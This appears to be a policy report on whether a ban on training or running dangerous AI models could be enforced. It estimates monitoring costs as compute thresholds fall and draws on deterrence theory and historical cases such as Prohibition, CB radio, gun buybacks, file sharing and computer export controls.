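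To control model weights, the authorities would watch the few developers able to train a dangerous model, the data centres that store its weights, and the websites that distribute models, rather than search people's devices. MIRI thinks it may be possible to monitor every copy of a deployed model if its weights stay secure in a small number of data centres. Controlling weights is the most promising measure for ordinary devices, but it has to succeed before the weights get out, because deleting a file from a website doesn't remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

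### From monitoring training to monitoring inference

A ban on training is comparatively easy to check because training a large model takes many chips, fast connections between them and a lot of time. Inspectors can look for these without judging what the model is for. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can do catastrophic harm simply by running, governments also have to control inference, which would require more invasive measures.

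Running a model takes much less hardware than training one. Sixteen H100s would need more than eight years to train the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 at MIRI's rate, but they have enough memory to run it, and the draft treaty doesn't require anyone to register them. If a dangerous model were small enough to run on a 24 GB gaming GPU, the authorities would have to monitor about 7 million owners instead of the 20,000 or so who have clusters above the draft's limit.

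Inspectors would also have far less time to find the hardware. The draft can allow two years to find a cluster of 16 H100e because the cluster needs about that long to finish a banned training run. A downloaded model can be used as soon as it loads. If it can design a weapon or write a working cyberattack in an afternoon, inspectors who find the computer a month later would be too late to prevent that.

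Monitoring would also become harder in large data centres. The draft lets them keep running existing models, and slow cables help prevent training but don't prevent inference. A reader commenting on *is a pause enforceable new paper out*, the forum post announcing Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, objects that allowing inference makes monitoring harder because the chips will be busy anyway. Inspectors would have to know what people were asking the models to do, which may involve private conversations or trade secrets. Some AI companies already screen requests for help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues don't know how complete that screening is or whether it would remain reliable with more capable models.

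An August 2025 assessment concluded that using existing models wouldn't obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so inference didn't yet need the same scrutiny as training. A model that could automate AI research would change this. People could use it to find more efficient algorithms, which would lower the compute needed to train the next dangerous model. A government that failed to control inference would then find its limits on training harder to enforce too.

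The range of hardware a ban has to monitor depends largely on who holds the weights. If a dangerous model exists only in a few secure data centres, a government can concentrate on those buildings and on preventing theft. After a leak or an open release, it has to consider every machine with enough memory to run the model.

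## How does the cost of monitoring grow as the threshold falls?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as the threshold falls, because more people and organisations could then break the rules. They don't estimate how much more expensive. The simple model below, which is this report's own, gives a rough idea:

Yearly cost = (devices × cost of watching each) + (false alarms × cost of investigating each) + burden on lawful owners

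A "device" is anything inspectors have to check separately. A data centre with ten thousand chips counts as one device, while ten thousand gaming PCs in different homes count as ten thousand. The burden on lawful owners is what the rules impose on people who do nothing wrong, such as time spent on paperwork.

If nothing else changes, the amount of monitoring, the number of false alarms and the amount of paperwork all rise in proportion to the number of devices.

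### How fast the count grows

Suppose the number of devices above a threshold T is proportional to 1/T^b. If b is 1, halving the threshold doubles the count. If b is 0.5, the threshold has to fall to a quarter before the count doubles. When better algorithms force the threshold down by a factor of a each year, the count grows by a factor of a^b a year. If a is 6, one of the main estimates given earlier, the count grows sixfold a year when b is 1 and about 2.4-fold when b is 0.5.

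The census of owners gives a b of about 1.04 over its whole range, so the count grows about 6.5-fold a year on average. The rate differs greatly from one range to the next:

| Fall in the threshold | b | Yearly growth in owners | Time to cross this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 16 H100e | 0.82 | 4.4x | 3.6 years |
| 16 to 1 H100e | 0.58 | 2.8x | 1.5 years |
| 1 to 0.1 H100e | 1.85 | 27x | 1.3 years |
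| 0.1 to 0.01 H100e | 1.33 | 11x | 1.3 years |
| 0.01 to 0.001 H100e | 1.12 | 7.5x | 1.3 years |

The number of owners would grow three- to fourfold a year for the first five years, then 27-fold a year once the threshold reached gaming GPUs. A government that based its next budget on the earlier growth, as it reasonably might, would plan for too few owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of the number of data centres above 10 megawatts and above 0.1 megawatts, which allow a rough check on the first row. The estimates imply that lowering the minimum size a hundredfold multiplies the number of sites by between 7.5 and 90, which gives a b between 0.44 and 0.98. The census figure of 0.82 lies within that range, although the estimates count all data centres, not only those used for AI.

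The count's growth depends more on the rate of algorithmic progress than on the slope. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the count grows about 3.1-fold, and if they improve sixtyfold, it grows about 70-fold. If the devices people own also become 1.4 times faster each year, growth in the sixfold case rises from 6.5-fold to about 9-fold.

### What inspections cost now

The best available guide to the cost of inspecting a site is the IAEA, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) lists a regular budget of €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. That works out at about €130,000 per location and €57,000 per verification. The budget also pays for laboratories, satellite images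 and analysis, so a visit by itself costs less. However, the budget excludes voluntary contributions from member states.

The next table applies €130,000 to each site in the census. The last column compares this with the price of the hardware, converted at roughly $1.15 to the euro.

| Sites | Number | Yearly cost of inspection | Cost per site compared with the price of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
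| Data centres above 10,000 H100e | 550 | €70 million | 0.05% for 10,000 H100s |
| Clusters of 16 to 10,000 H100e | 30,000 | €4 billion | 30% for 16 H100s |
| Smaller groups of data-centre chips | 100,000 | €13 billion | 80% for six H100s |
| Gaming GPUs with 24 GB or more | 7 million | €900 billion | 60 times a $2,500 card |
| Computers with 16 GB usable for AI | 150 million | €20 trillion | 150 times a $1,000 PC |

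The figure in the first row is too low for the draft treaty, which would give inspectors continuous access. NEI Magazine reports that IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, or about 11 days per location. The agency's verification budget works out to about €12,000 for each of those days. Keeping one inspector at each of the 550 largest data centres all year would therefore cost about €2.5 billion. That is still modest, since even at the smallest of these sites the inspector would cost less than 2% of the price of the chips.

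IAEA-style inspection becomes hard to justify somewhere in the range covered by the second row. Each year, it would add about 5% to the cost of a cluster of 100 H100s, but almost a third to the cost of a cluster of 16. Inspecting household devices would be infeasible because it would cost about as much as the European Union's annual GDP (last row).

Inspectors could visit only a sample of sites. Visiting one cluster in twenty each year would cut the cost in the second row from €4 billion to €200 million. But the average cluster would then wait twenty years for a visit, and sixteen H100s could finish a banned training run in two years. The IAEA saves effort by concentrating on the material closest to use in a weapon. A compute inspectorate could likewise visit the largest clusters most often, but it is most likely to have missed the smallest ones.

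Money and staff would also have to grow much faster than they have at the IAEA. Its member states kept the 2026 budget at the 2025 level, rejecting a proposal to adjust it for inflation, though the IAEA reports that the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities it supervises keep increasing. In a statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, the EU said that members still owed €124.2 million for that year, nearly a third of what they had been asked to pay. If a compute inspectorate had a flat budget while the number of devices it covered grew 6.5-fold a year, its budget per device would fall by 85% a year.

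Trained inspectors are scarce too. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 11 new inspectors completed the six-month introductory course in the year to June 2025, and 11 more began it in March. Visiting 30,000 clusters for 11 days each would take 330,000 days in the field, more than twenty times the IAEA's total. If each inspector spent 100 days a year in the field, the visits would require about 3,300 inspectors. Governments could train people faster than the IAEA, which is hiring for an organisation that isn't expanding, but they would still need working data centres to train them in and operators willing to host the courses.

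Even these comparisons understate the cost of enforcing a ban. The IAEA mostly visits sites that governments have declared, where it can check the operators' accounts. An inspectorate for AI chips would also have to search for owners who had declared nothing.

### False alarms

Suppose a government monitors 100 million devices, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a false alarm in a given year. Investigators would then have 10,000 cases a year even if nobody broke the ban, which is more than three times the number of field verifications the IAEA carries out.

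Investigators would struggle to find the real violations among the false alarms. If 100 of the owners were breaking the ban and the monitor caught 90 of them, investigators would receive 10,090 alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred would be real. Most people whose computers were searched would be innocent, and investigators who rarely found anything might start to treat alarms as routine.

One false alarm per 10,000 devices a year is also a demanding standard. A monitor that checked every device once a day would make 36.5 billion checks a year, so it could raise only one false alarm in about 3.7 million checks. There is no evidence yet that a detector for AI training can be that accurate. The 95% accuracy mentioned earlier falls far short. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone, and says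 such figures are needed before regulators rely on the method.

Searching for hidden sites also produces more false alarms as the sites get smaller. Only 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers like those of a 1,000 H100e site, but 43% have packaged air-conditioning units, which can cool a site of 100 H100e. On this evidence, about fourteen times as many buildings resemble the smaller site from outside as resemble the larger one.

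Requiring two methods to flag a building reduces false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that satellite images and electricity records are independent. If each method wrongly flagged one building in a hundred, both would wrongly flag only one in 10,000. But a violator would then have to evade only one of them, for example by generating electricity on site.

Monitors on people's own devices would sometimes stop reporting, which would add another kind of false alarm. The IAEA says that its cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems were more than 99.9% reliable in the year to June 2025, or fewer than one failure per thousand uses. If one household monitor in a thousand failed each year, 100,000 of the 100 million devices would stop reporting. Investigators couldn't tell from the missing reports alone whether a monitor had broken or its owner had disabled it.

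Old devices would cause far more trouble than broken monitors. If computers last about five years, 20 million of the 100 million go out of use every year. If the draft treaty's rule for broken AI chips applied to them, inspectors would have to certify the destruction of every one. That is several thousand times the number of verifications the IAEA carries out. A government would probably have to take owners' word that they had thrown a computer away, so a violator could keep one running and claim to have discarded it.

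### Can automation keep the cost down?

One objection to these figures is that software can monitor many devices for little more than it costs to monitor a few. The progress that lowers the threshold should also make AI monitors better and cheaper. If the cost per device fell 6.5-fold a year, the total cost would stay the same as the number of devices rose 6.5-fold a year.

Automation seems to have helped the IAEA absorb a growing workload without replacing field visits. The agency has approved software that uses deep learning to review surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada, and reports that inspectors spend substantially less time on that work. Equipment that sends its data to headquarters also saves inspectors from collecting it on site. But the agency still made more than 3,000 field verifications in both 2023 and 2024.

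Some checks on chips could be extremely cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a system to check chips' locations, using several dozen servers around the world, would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. That cost comes to about one cent per chip a year if spread over four years and the roughly 20 million AI chips sold by the end of 2025. However, the system would show only where a chip was, and it would work only for chips that can prove their identity securely.

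Using AI to monitor each device's activity would cost more, though perhaps not much more. If the monitor read 10,000 tokens of activity records per device per day, at $0.10 per million tokens, covering 100 million devices would cost about $37 million a year, or 37 cents per device. The price of running a model of fixed ability has recently fallen five- to tenfold a year, so the cost of monitoring each device could plausibly fall about as fast as the average number of devices rises.

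The other two terms are harder to reduce. The table shows all three for 100 million devices, using assumed figures to illustrate which terms matter.

| Term | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Watching, at 37 cents per device | $37 million | $37 million |
| False alarms, at $1,000 per investigation | 1 per 10,000 devices: $10 million | 1 per 20 devices: $5 billion |
| Lawful owners' time, at $20 an hour | 5 minutes each: $170 million | 2 hours each: $4 billion |
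| Total | about $210 million | about $9 billion |

The low case costs about as much as the IAEA's nuclear verification, so expense alone wouldn't make monitoring household computers impossible. The high case costs more than forty times as much. The AI monitor costs the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the number of mistakes and the demands on owners. A cheaper monitor would save at most $37 million.

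A more capable AI model could reduce mistakes by reviewing each alarm and sending investigators only the cases it couldn't explain. If it cleared 99% of the 5 million false alarms in the high case, 50,000 would remain, and investigating them would cost $50 million instead of $5 billion. The model would need to see in detail what owners were doing on their computers. It would also clear some real violators, especially those who had learned what an innocent explanation looks like.

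Automation saves much less labor on work that people have to do in person. Somebody still has to visit the address, seize the machine and hear the owner's appeal. Owners also still spend time installing the monitor, registering a resale or proving that an old computer is gone.

If a small part of the cost per device stays fixed while the rest falls, it soon makes up most of the total. Suppose that 99% of the cost per device is automated and falls 6.5-fold a year, which exactly offsets the growth in the number of devices, while the other 1% stays fixed. Total spending on the automated part then stays constant, while spending on the fixed part grows 6.5-fold a year. The fixed part overtakes the automated part after about two and a half years and is about 18 times as large after four.

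The count's rapid growth ends once the ban covers nearly every phone. If the threshold fell sixfold a year, it would drop from 10,000 H100e to that level in about nine years. After that, further automation would reduce the total cost instead of just slowing its growth. The hardest period would come earlier, when the threshold reached gaming GPUs and the count rose 27-fold a year. Even a tenfold yearly fall in the price of AI could not offset that increase.

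The low case also assumes that owners leave the monitor running, but anyone planning to train or run a forbidden model would have every reason to turn it off. The $210 million would therefore pay mostly for monitoring people who obey the ban, and it includes no money for finding violators.

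## Can penalties deter violations when millions own the banned capability?

A government that can't find most violators could try to deter them with heavy penalties, since even a small chance of severe punishment might put people off. Economists have worked out this theory in detail, and several governments have relied on it to control things that millions of people already owned.

### How large would the fine have to be?

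The standard theory is an economic model from 1968, reprinted in Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974). It assumes that people break a law if they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time and money in other ways. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, a penalty deters if

p × f > g

where p is the chance of punishment, f is the penalty in money and g is the gain from breaking the law.

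Suppose a ban covers 100 million owners, breaking it is worth $10,000 to each of them, and inspectors make 10,000 random checks a year. Each owner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being checked that year, so the fine has to exceed $100 million to deter violations, which almost no owner could pay. The table repeats the calculation for the numbers of owners estimated earlier.

| Owners covered | Number | Chance of a check in a year | Fine needed |
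|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters above 16 H100e | 20,000 | 1 in 2 | $20,000 |
| All data-centre chips | 100,000 | 1 in 10 | $100,000 |
| Gaming GPUs with 24 GB or more | 7 million | 1 in 700 | $7 million |
| Computers with 16 GB usable for AI | 150 million | 1 in 15,000 | $150 million |
| Recent phones | 2 billion | 1 in 200,000 | $2 billion |

Most organisations that own a cluster could pay the fines in the first two rows, so the threat is believable. Few households could pay $7 million. A fine that exceeds a person's wealth deters them no more than losing all of it would, and for someone with $200,000, a 1 in 10,000 chance of that is an expected loss of only $20. Prison has the same problem. If a person would give up $100,000 to avoid a year in prison, it would take a thousand-year sentence to match a $100 million fine.

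Becker's model seems to favour enormous penalties. If deterrence depends only on p × f, the chance of conviction times the fine, a government can halve p, double f and deter as much crime with fewer police. Becker sees this pattern in English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when the state caught few criminals but punished them severely. He also notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is harsh.

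Another drawback is that offenders seem to respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size. Becker cites two studies of seven serious crimes in American states, in which a change in the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than a proportional change in the punishment. His model can explain this only if offenders enjoy risk. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, gives the more ordinary explanation that many offenders are impulsive or badly informed, and that people in general give too little weight to small risks of disaster. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, likewise argues that people act on the risk they perceive. Someone who has never heard of anyone being inspected will probably treat a chance of 1 in 10,000 as zero.

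Better information would help far more than a bigger fine. In the example, inspectors choose owners at random, but they could use tip-offs and sales records to find likely violators. If a violator were 1,000 times as likely to get a visit as other owners, the chance of a visit would be 1 in 10, and a fine of $100,000 would be enough.

### When violators overwhelm the enforcers

Unlike in the worked example, one person's risk often depends on how many others offend, because police and courts can handle only so many cases. When offences become more common and enforcement doesn't grow with them, each offender's risk falls, which encourages more people to offend, an effect Kleiman calls enforcement swamping.

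He illustrates it with 1,000 commuters who can park legally for $10 or illegally at the risk of a $30 ticket. One ticket-writer can issue 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, each driver has a 1 in 10 chance of a ticket and expects to lose $3, so nobody has a reason to pay $10. If everyone parks legally, the first driver to break the rule is certain to get a ticket, so nobody does. The same fine and the same ticket-writer can therefore produce complete compliance or none.

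The tipping point between the two is 300 illegal parkers. At that number, the chance of a ticket is one in three and the expected loss is exactly $10. If slightly fewer drivers break the rule, breaking it costs more than obeying and the number keeps falling. If slightly more do, it keeps rising. In general,

tipping point = cases the authorities can handle × penalty / gain

The parking authority could hire three more ticket-writers until drivers changed their habits, then reassign the extra staff. Kleiman's cheaper solution is to have the single ticket-writer start at the front of the car park every day, so that the first 100 cars always get a ticket. Those drivers learn to pay. As fewer cars at the front need tickets, the ticket-writer reaches cars further back, until drivers comply throughout the car park. Announcing the plan makes it work faster, because drivers don't have to discover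 the new risk by being ticketed.

*The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) adds that tipping a group into compliance can reduce the total amount of punishment, because a credible threat rarely has to be carried out. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (Kleiman, 2009) cites two examples, a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point that needed few arrests and HOPE, a probation programme in Hawaii that answered every failed drug test with a short, immediate stay in jail. A later trial in four other states weakened the evidence for HOPE, finding little or no reduction in new arrests.

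Swamping would work differently under a ban on consumer hardware, because violations are much harder to see than badly parked cars. If inspectors choose homes at random, the chance of a check stays at 1 in 10,000 however many owners break the ban. If they respond to alarms, then at the earlier rate of one false alarm per 10,000 devices, innocent owners would trigger enough alarms to use up all 10,000 inspections.

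Concentrating enforcement would work best where authorities can rank owners by the danger they pose. They could announce that they will pursue every unregistered cluster above 1,000 H100e, then move to smaller ones as the large ones disappear. The draft treaty's registration deadlines follow the same order. But owners of small clusters would know they were not yet targets, and could use the delay to finish a banned training run.

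Kleiman also admits that compliance can collapse again if everyone breaks the rule on the same day. He thinks this is unlikely for parking because commuters don't plan their offences together. Software makes simultaneous violations easier, because thousands of people might download a popular banned model within hours of its publication without agreeing to break the law together.

### Alcohol

Between 1920 and 1933, the US Constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, though drinking stayed legal. Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that consumption first fell to about 30% of its pre-ban level, then rose to 60–70% within several years and was about the same immediately after the ban ended.

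The recovery in consumption is consistent with swamping but doesn't prove it. Illegal brewers and distillers also needed time to build up their business, so consumption would have risen as they grew even if the police had kept up.

Later estimates of the ban's effect are smaller. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that it reduced cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes, by 10–20%. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. One possible reason is that illegal suppliers avoided taxes and regulations, which kept prices from rising much. Together, these studies suggest that Prohibition probably reduced drinking, but by a large amount only at the start.

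### Citizens' band radio

Citizens' band (CB) radio, a cheap two-way radio service for the American public, resembles consumer AI hardware more closely. People bought the radios legally in shops, and the government tried to control how they used them at home or in a truck. Users needed a licence, had to identify themselves on the air and could not use the service for idle conversation.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could not keep up with violations on citizens band radio. Licences rose from 1.1 million to 1.5 million in the first half of 1975 and covered almost 6 million transmitters, according to GAO's *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975), an audit for the US Congress. The FCC planned 13 travelling teams to track down violators but had money for only four. A team could take up to an hour to locate one offender, and its visits had no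 lasting effect on violations.

The penalties were also too small to deter violations. The FCC routinely reduced its $100 fines to $25 for most offences, and federal prosecutors were reluctant to pursue people who refused to pay such small amounts. In the 1974 financial year, the FCC issued 1,159 fines and collected $55,011, or roughly five cents for every licence in the country. By Becker's rule, a selfish user would have obeyed only if obeying cost less than five cents a year.

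Getting a CB radio licence exposed users to fines. The FCC could fine licensed users but had no power to fine unlicensed ones, who usually received a warning letter for the same offence. When it inspected trucks with CB radios, nearly 57% of the operators had no licence. A compute register could similarly discourage owners from declaring their chips if inspectors mostly visited those who had declared them.

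By 1982, a smaller share of CB users lacked a licence. *FCC Ready to Set Aside CB License Requirement* (Mayer, 1982), a Washington Post report, cited Congress's estimate that 2 million people, or about 10% of users, were unlicensed. The FCC had cut the price of a five-year licence from $20 to $4 and was approving every application automatically. Compliance had become easy, but the licence no longer served a useful purpose, and Congress and the FCC thought issuing 55,000 a month only tied up staff.

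The FCC dropped the requirement in 1983. The craze was already over by then, according to the encyclopedia entry *Citizens Band (CB) Radio*. The FCC could drop it without much harm because the worst result was a crowded radio channel. It also kept its rules on the equipment, which are easier to enforce because there are far fewer manufacturers than users.

### Guns

Guns are a harder test, because owners often care strongly about keeping them and governments have more reason to insist on compliance. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, Connecticut and New York required people who already owned certain semi-automatic weapons to register them. Australia in 1996 and New Zealand in 2019 responded to mass shootings by banning many semi-automatic guns and buying them back. The figures below are approximate and exclude homemade guns.

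| Place | Measure | Guns registered or handed in | Estimated number covered | Implied compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Registration | 50,000 | up to 350,000 | 14% or more |
| New York | Registration | 44,000 | up to 1 million | 4% or more |
| New Zealand | Ban and buyback | 56,000 | 55,000 to 240,000 | 23% to nearly all |
| Australia | Ban and buyback | 650,000 | no agreed figure | unknown |

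The high estimates for Connecticut and New York came from the gun industry, which opposed the laws and may have overstated the number of weapons. But even if those estimates were three times the true number, fewer than half of the weapons in Connecticut and about one in eight in New York were registered. Failure to register was a crime in both states, but owners had good reason to think that nobody would search for unregistered weapons.

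New Zealand's government can't tell whether it collected a quarter of the banned guns or almost all of them, because it had no register of most guns before the ban. A ban on gaming GPUs would start with the same problem. A government might collect a million cards, but without sales records nobody would know how many remained.

Australia's gun ban is the best example of a ban that worked. The buyback removed about a fifth of the country's guns, and gun deaths fell in the following years. Researchers disagree about how much of that fall the law caused, because gun deaths were already declining, but Australia did not have another mass shooting on the scale of the one that prompted the ban for more than two decades. The government paid owners for the guns they surrendered, applied the ban nationwide, and made guns harder to replace through strict licensing and import rules.

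Governments could afford to buy back consumer hardware. Buying the roughly 8 million gaming GPUs with at least 24 GB of memory at $2,500 each would cost $20 billion once, compared with the earlier estimate of €900 billion a year to inspect their owners. A buyback would leave fewer machines to monitor, but people who want a card for something forbidden would be the most likely to refuse the money. Governments would also have to stop sales of new cards, or owners could use the payment to buy a replacement.

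### File sharing

File sharing is the closest case to a leaked AI model, because people could copy files at home. Between 2003 and 2008, the American record industry accused or sued about 35,000 people for sharing music online. Most settled for a few thousand dollars.

If 20 million Americans were sharing music, each had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of legal action in a given year. With a typical settlement of $4,000, the expected cost was around $1.40 a year, less than the price of two songs. Pew Research Center surveys suggested that the share of internet users who downloaded music halved after the first lawsuits and then partly recovered. Publicity seems to have temporarily made the risk look larger than it was. Some people may also have kept downloading but stopped admitting it.

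The music industry also tried very large penalties. In 2009, a jury ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset of Minnesota to pay $1.92 million for sharing 24 songs. The trial judge cut the sum to $54,000, and an appeals court later set it at $222,000, which she said she could not pay. The case shows that courts resist imposing heavy penalties and that ordinary people don't have the money to pay them.

### Training is different, because few people want to do it

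Most people who drank during Prohibition, used CB radio without a license or shared music illegally wanted to do what was banned. But hardly anyone with a gaming PC wants to train a dangerous AI model, and most couldn't. If one owner in a million wanted to, there would be only 100 people to deter among 100 million owners. A small team of inspectors could handle that many if it knew where to look.

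The gain for those few could be far more than $10,000. If a company expected to earn $1 billion from a banned model and had an even chance of being punished, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion to deter it. Even a fine that large might not deter people who act from conviction, who work for a government that has promised to protect them, or who expect a superintelligent system to put them beyond the reach of any court. Punishment after a catastrophe would come too late to help anyone, so the threat of punishment has to prevent the violation.

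Fear of the technology itself might deter some of these people. Someone who believed that a model would probably kill everyone, including its maker, would gain nothing by training it. The most likely violators are therefore people who think the danger is exaggerated or who trust themselves to control the result. A government could try to persuade them, which would be cheaper than searching 100 million homes, but people who have spent years on a project are often hard to convince.

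Running a banned model is closer to sharing music. If the model wrote better software or gave better medical advice than the legal ones, millions of people might want it, and many would doubt that their own harmless use put anyone at risk. A professional could plausibly save $10,000 a year by using it. Penalties would then have to deter large numbers of willing violators, which the record industry failed to do, as well as the few people who wanted to do serious harm.

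### How many violations can a ban survive?

Alcohol bans and gun laws can do some good even when many people ignore them, because each drink avoided or gun removed reduces the harm a little. But a ban on a technology that could cause a catastrophe may fail completely after one successful violation.

Suppose 100 people a year would try to train a dangerous model if nothing stopped them, and each attempt had a 5% chance of success. If penalties deterred 90 of them, ten attempts would remain, with a 40% chance that at least one succeeded. If penalties deterred 99, the risk would still be 5%. To reduce it to 1%, the authorities would have to deter or stop 99.8% of the attempts. These numbers are invented, but none of the earlier bans has been shown to come anywhere near that rate of compliance.

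Deterrence can still delay the first successful attempt. If the yearly risk of a success stayed at 40%, the first would come after 2.5 years on average, compared with 20 years if the risk stayed at 5%. That difference would matter a great deal to a government that wanted a pause while researchers worked on making AI safe. The risk would probably rise, though, because better algorithms would let more people make the attempt each year and give each attempt a better chance of success.

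## What happened when export controls reached mass-market computers and gaming GPUs?

The United States has twice restricted exports of computing hardware based on its speed, first for supercomputers in the 1980s and 1990s and then, since October 2022, for AI chips. Both times, consumer products caught up with the limit. Export controls are much milder than the ban in the draft treaty, because they restrict sales to certain countries and not ownership within the United States. But they are the longest record of what officials do when a limit on computing power starts to cover mass-market products.

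### Supercomputer limits that kept rising

Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed government approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. In January 1985, the Commerce Department let them export the first PCs, such as the IBM PC-XT, freely. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US government, explains that officials had no practical way to keep PCs out of any particular country, because factories around the world were making millions of them and selling them through countless dealers.

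The government kept its controls on the fastest machines. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main manufacturers, agreed to coordinate exports of the top ten or so models. In 1991 they replaced this list with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of a computer's peak speed. Buyers of anything faster could face conditions such as round-the-clock surveillance of the machine.

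The table gives the later limits for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Military buyers faced lower limits from 1996 to 2000. Most of the table's figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
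| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The export-control limit on computer speed rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which was 30 to 60 times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1992.

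Manufacturers pressed for most of these changes. When President Clinton visited the computer company Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's workstations had begun to exceed it. His administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS that year, but Japan would accept only 1,500. The Arms Control Association reported that by 1999 the White House expected to review one of its limits every six months.

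Export controls reached an ordinary desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, in 1999. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to countries such as China and Russia. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* gives the slowest G4 a speed of 0.8 to 3.2 billion operations per second, so its peak speed exceeded the threshold. Apple used this in an advertisement, claiming that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon for the first time and that Pentium PCs were harmless.

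The government had already decided to raise the limit, as Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* points out. In August, the Bureau of Export Administration (1999) published a rule setting the new notification level at 6,500 MTOPS, but by law the change had to wait about 180 days after the president's report to Congress, until January 2000. "Ban" is probably too strong a word for what Apple faced in China or Russia. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, an exporter had to give notice and wait ten days, and needed a licence for a civilian buyer only if a government department objected. Sales to a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, were effectively forbidden.

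Even a notification requirement becomes a burden when it covers a popular product. The same law required American officials to visit every computer above the limit after its delivery to one of these countries. In January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 visits, some of them to computers that no longer counted as advanced. If Apple had sold 10,000 G4s in these countries under the old limit, officials would have had to make 10,000 more visits.

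The government required fewer licences and passed much of this work to manufacturers instead of hiring enough staff to do it. GAO's *Export Controls*, an audit from the late 1990s, found that computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 financial year to 42 in 1997. Manufacturers had to check their customers and report who used the machines, but their reports were incomplete.

Officials sometimes raised the limits before the technology required it. President Bush's administration justified the 2002 increase by predicting that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO checked with the companies and reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that only one was making such a server. The prediction had come from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department had done no formal study to test it. The State Department defended the increase by arguing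 that buyers could link smaller computers together, but the Defense Department had concluded a few months earlier that such clusters were not comparable to a single fast machine.

By then few people defended MTOPS as a measure. In January 2001 President Clinton said he wanted to end the controls on computers because there was no meaningful standard for them, but the 1997 law kept them in place. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repeal. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate export controls, replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, the kind scientific simulations use. The United States had adopted the new measure by June 2006, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

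The new measure was based on 64-bit operations, so it was badly suited to AI, which mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Gaming GPUs scored very low on it because they have very little 64-bit speed. In 2024 the limit was 70 trillion weighted operations a second. A server with eight H100s easily exceeded this, but a top gaming card did not, according to PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China (updated)*.

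### When does a computer become uncontrollable?

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace this bargaining with a test officials could repeat every year. They argue that controls on fast computers make sense only if some important military work needs such computers, some hostile country could do that work, and governments can control who gets the machines. They treat the last condition as a matter of degree and list six features that affect it. The table applies their list to two modern products.

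| Feature | Control becomes hard when | Server with eight H100s | Gaming GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | the machine needs no special room | fits in a back room | fits inside a PC |
| Price | an entry-level system costs under $500,000 | about $250,000 | about $2,500 |
| Number in use | it passes a figure between 200 and several thousand | at least hundreds of thousands | many millions |
| Sales channel | dealers sell it, so no company sees the whole chain | server makers and resellers | shops and websites |
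| Expansion | owners can add processors without the maker's help | owners can connect more servers | owners can add cards |
| Age | second-hand sales begin, two to three years after launch | growing market | large market |

The $500,000 figure was the price below which many universities and company departments could buy a computer from their own budgets. The range for the number of machines in use came from manufacturers, who disagreed about how many they could keep track of.

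Gaming GPUs are uncontrollable by all six criteria. The H100 server is only slightly more controllable, although governments treat it as the controllable product. A manufacturer or cloud company may know where a server is, but the 1995 test gives no reason to expect that they will still know after a few resales.

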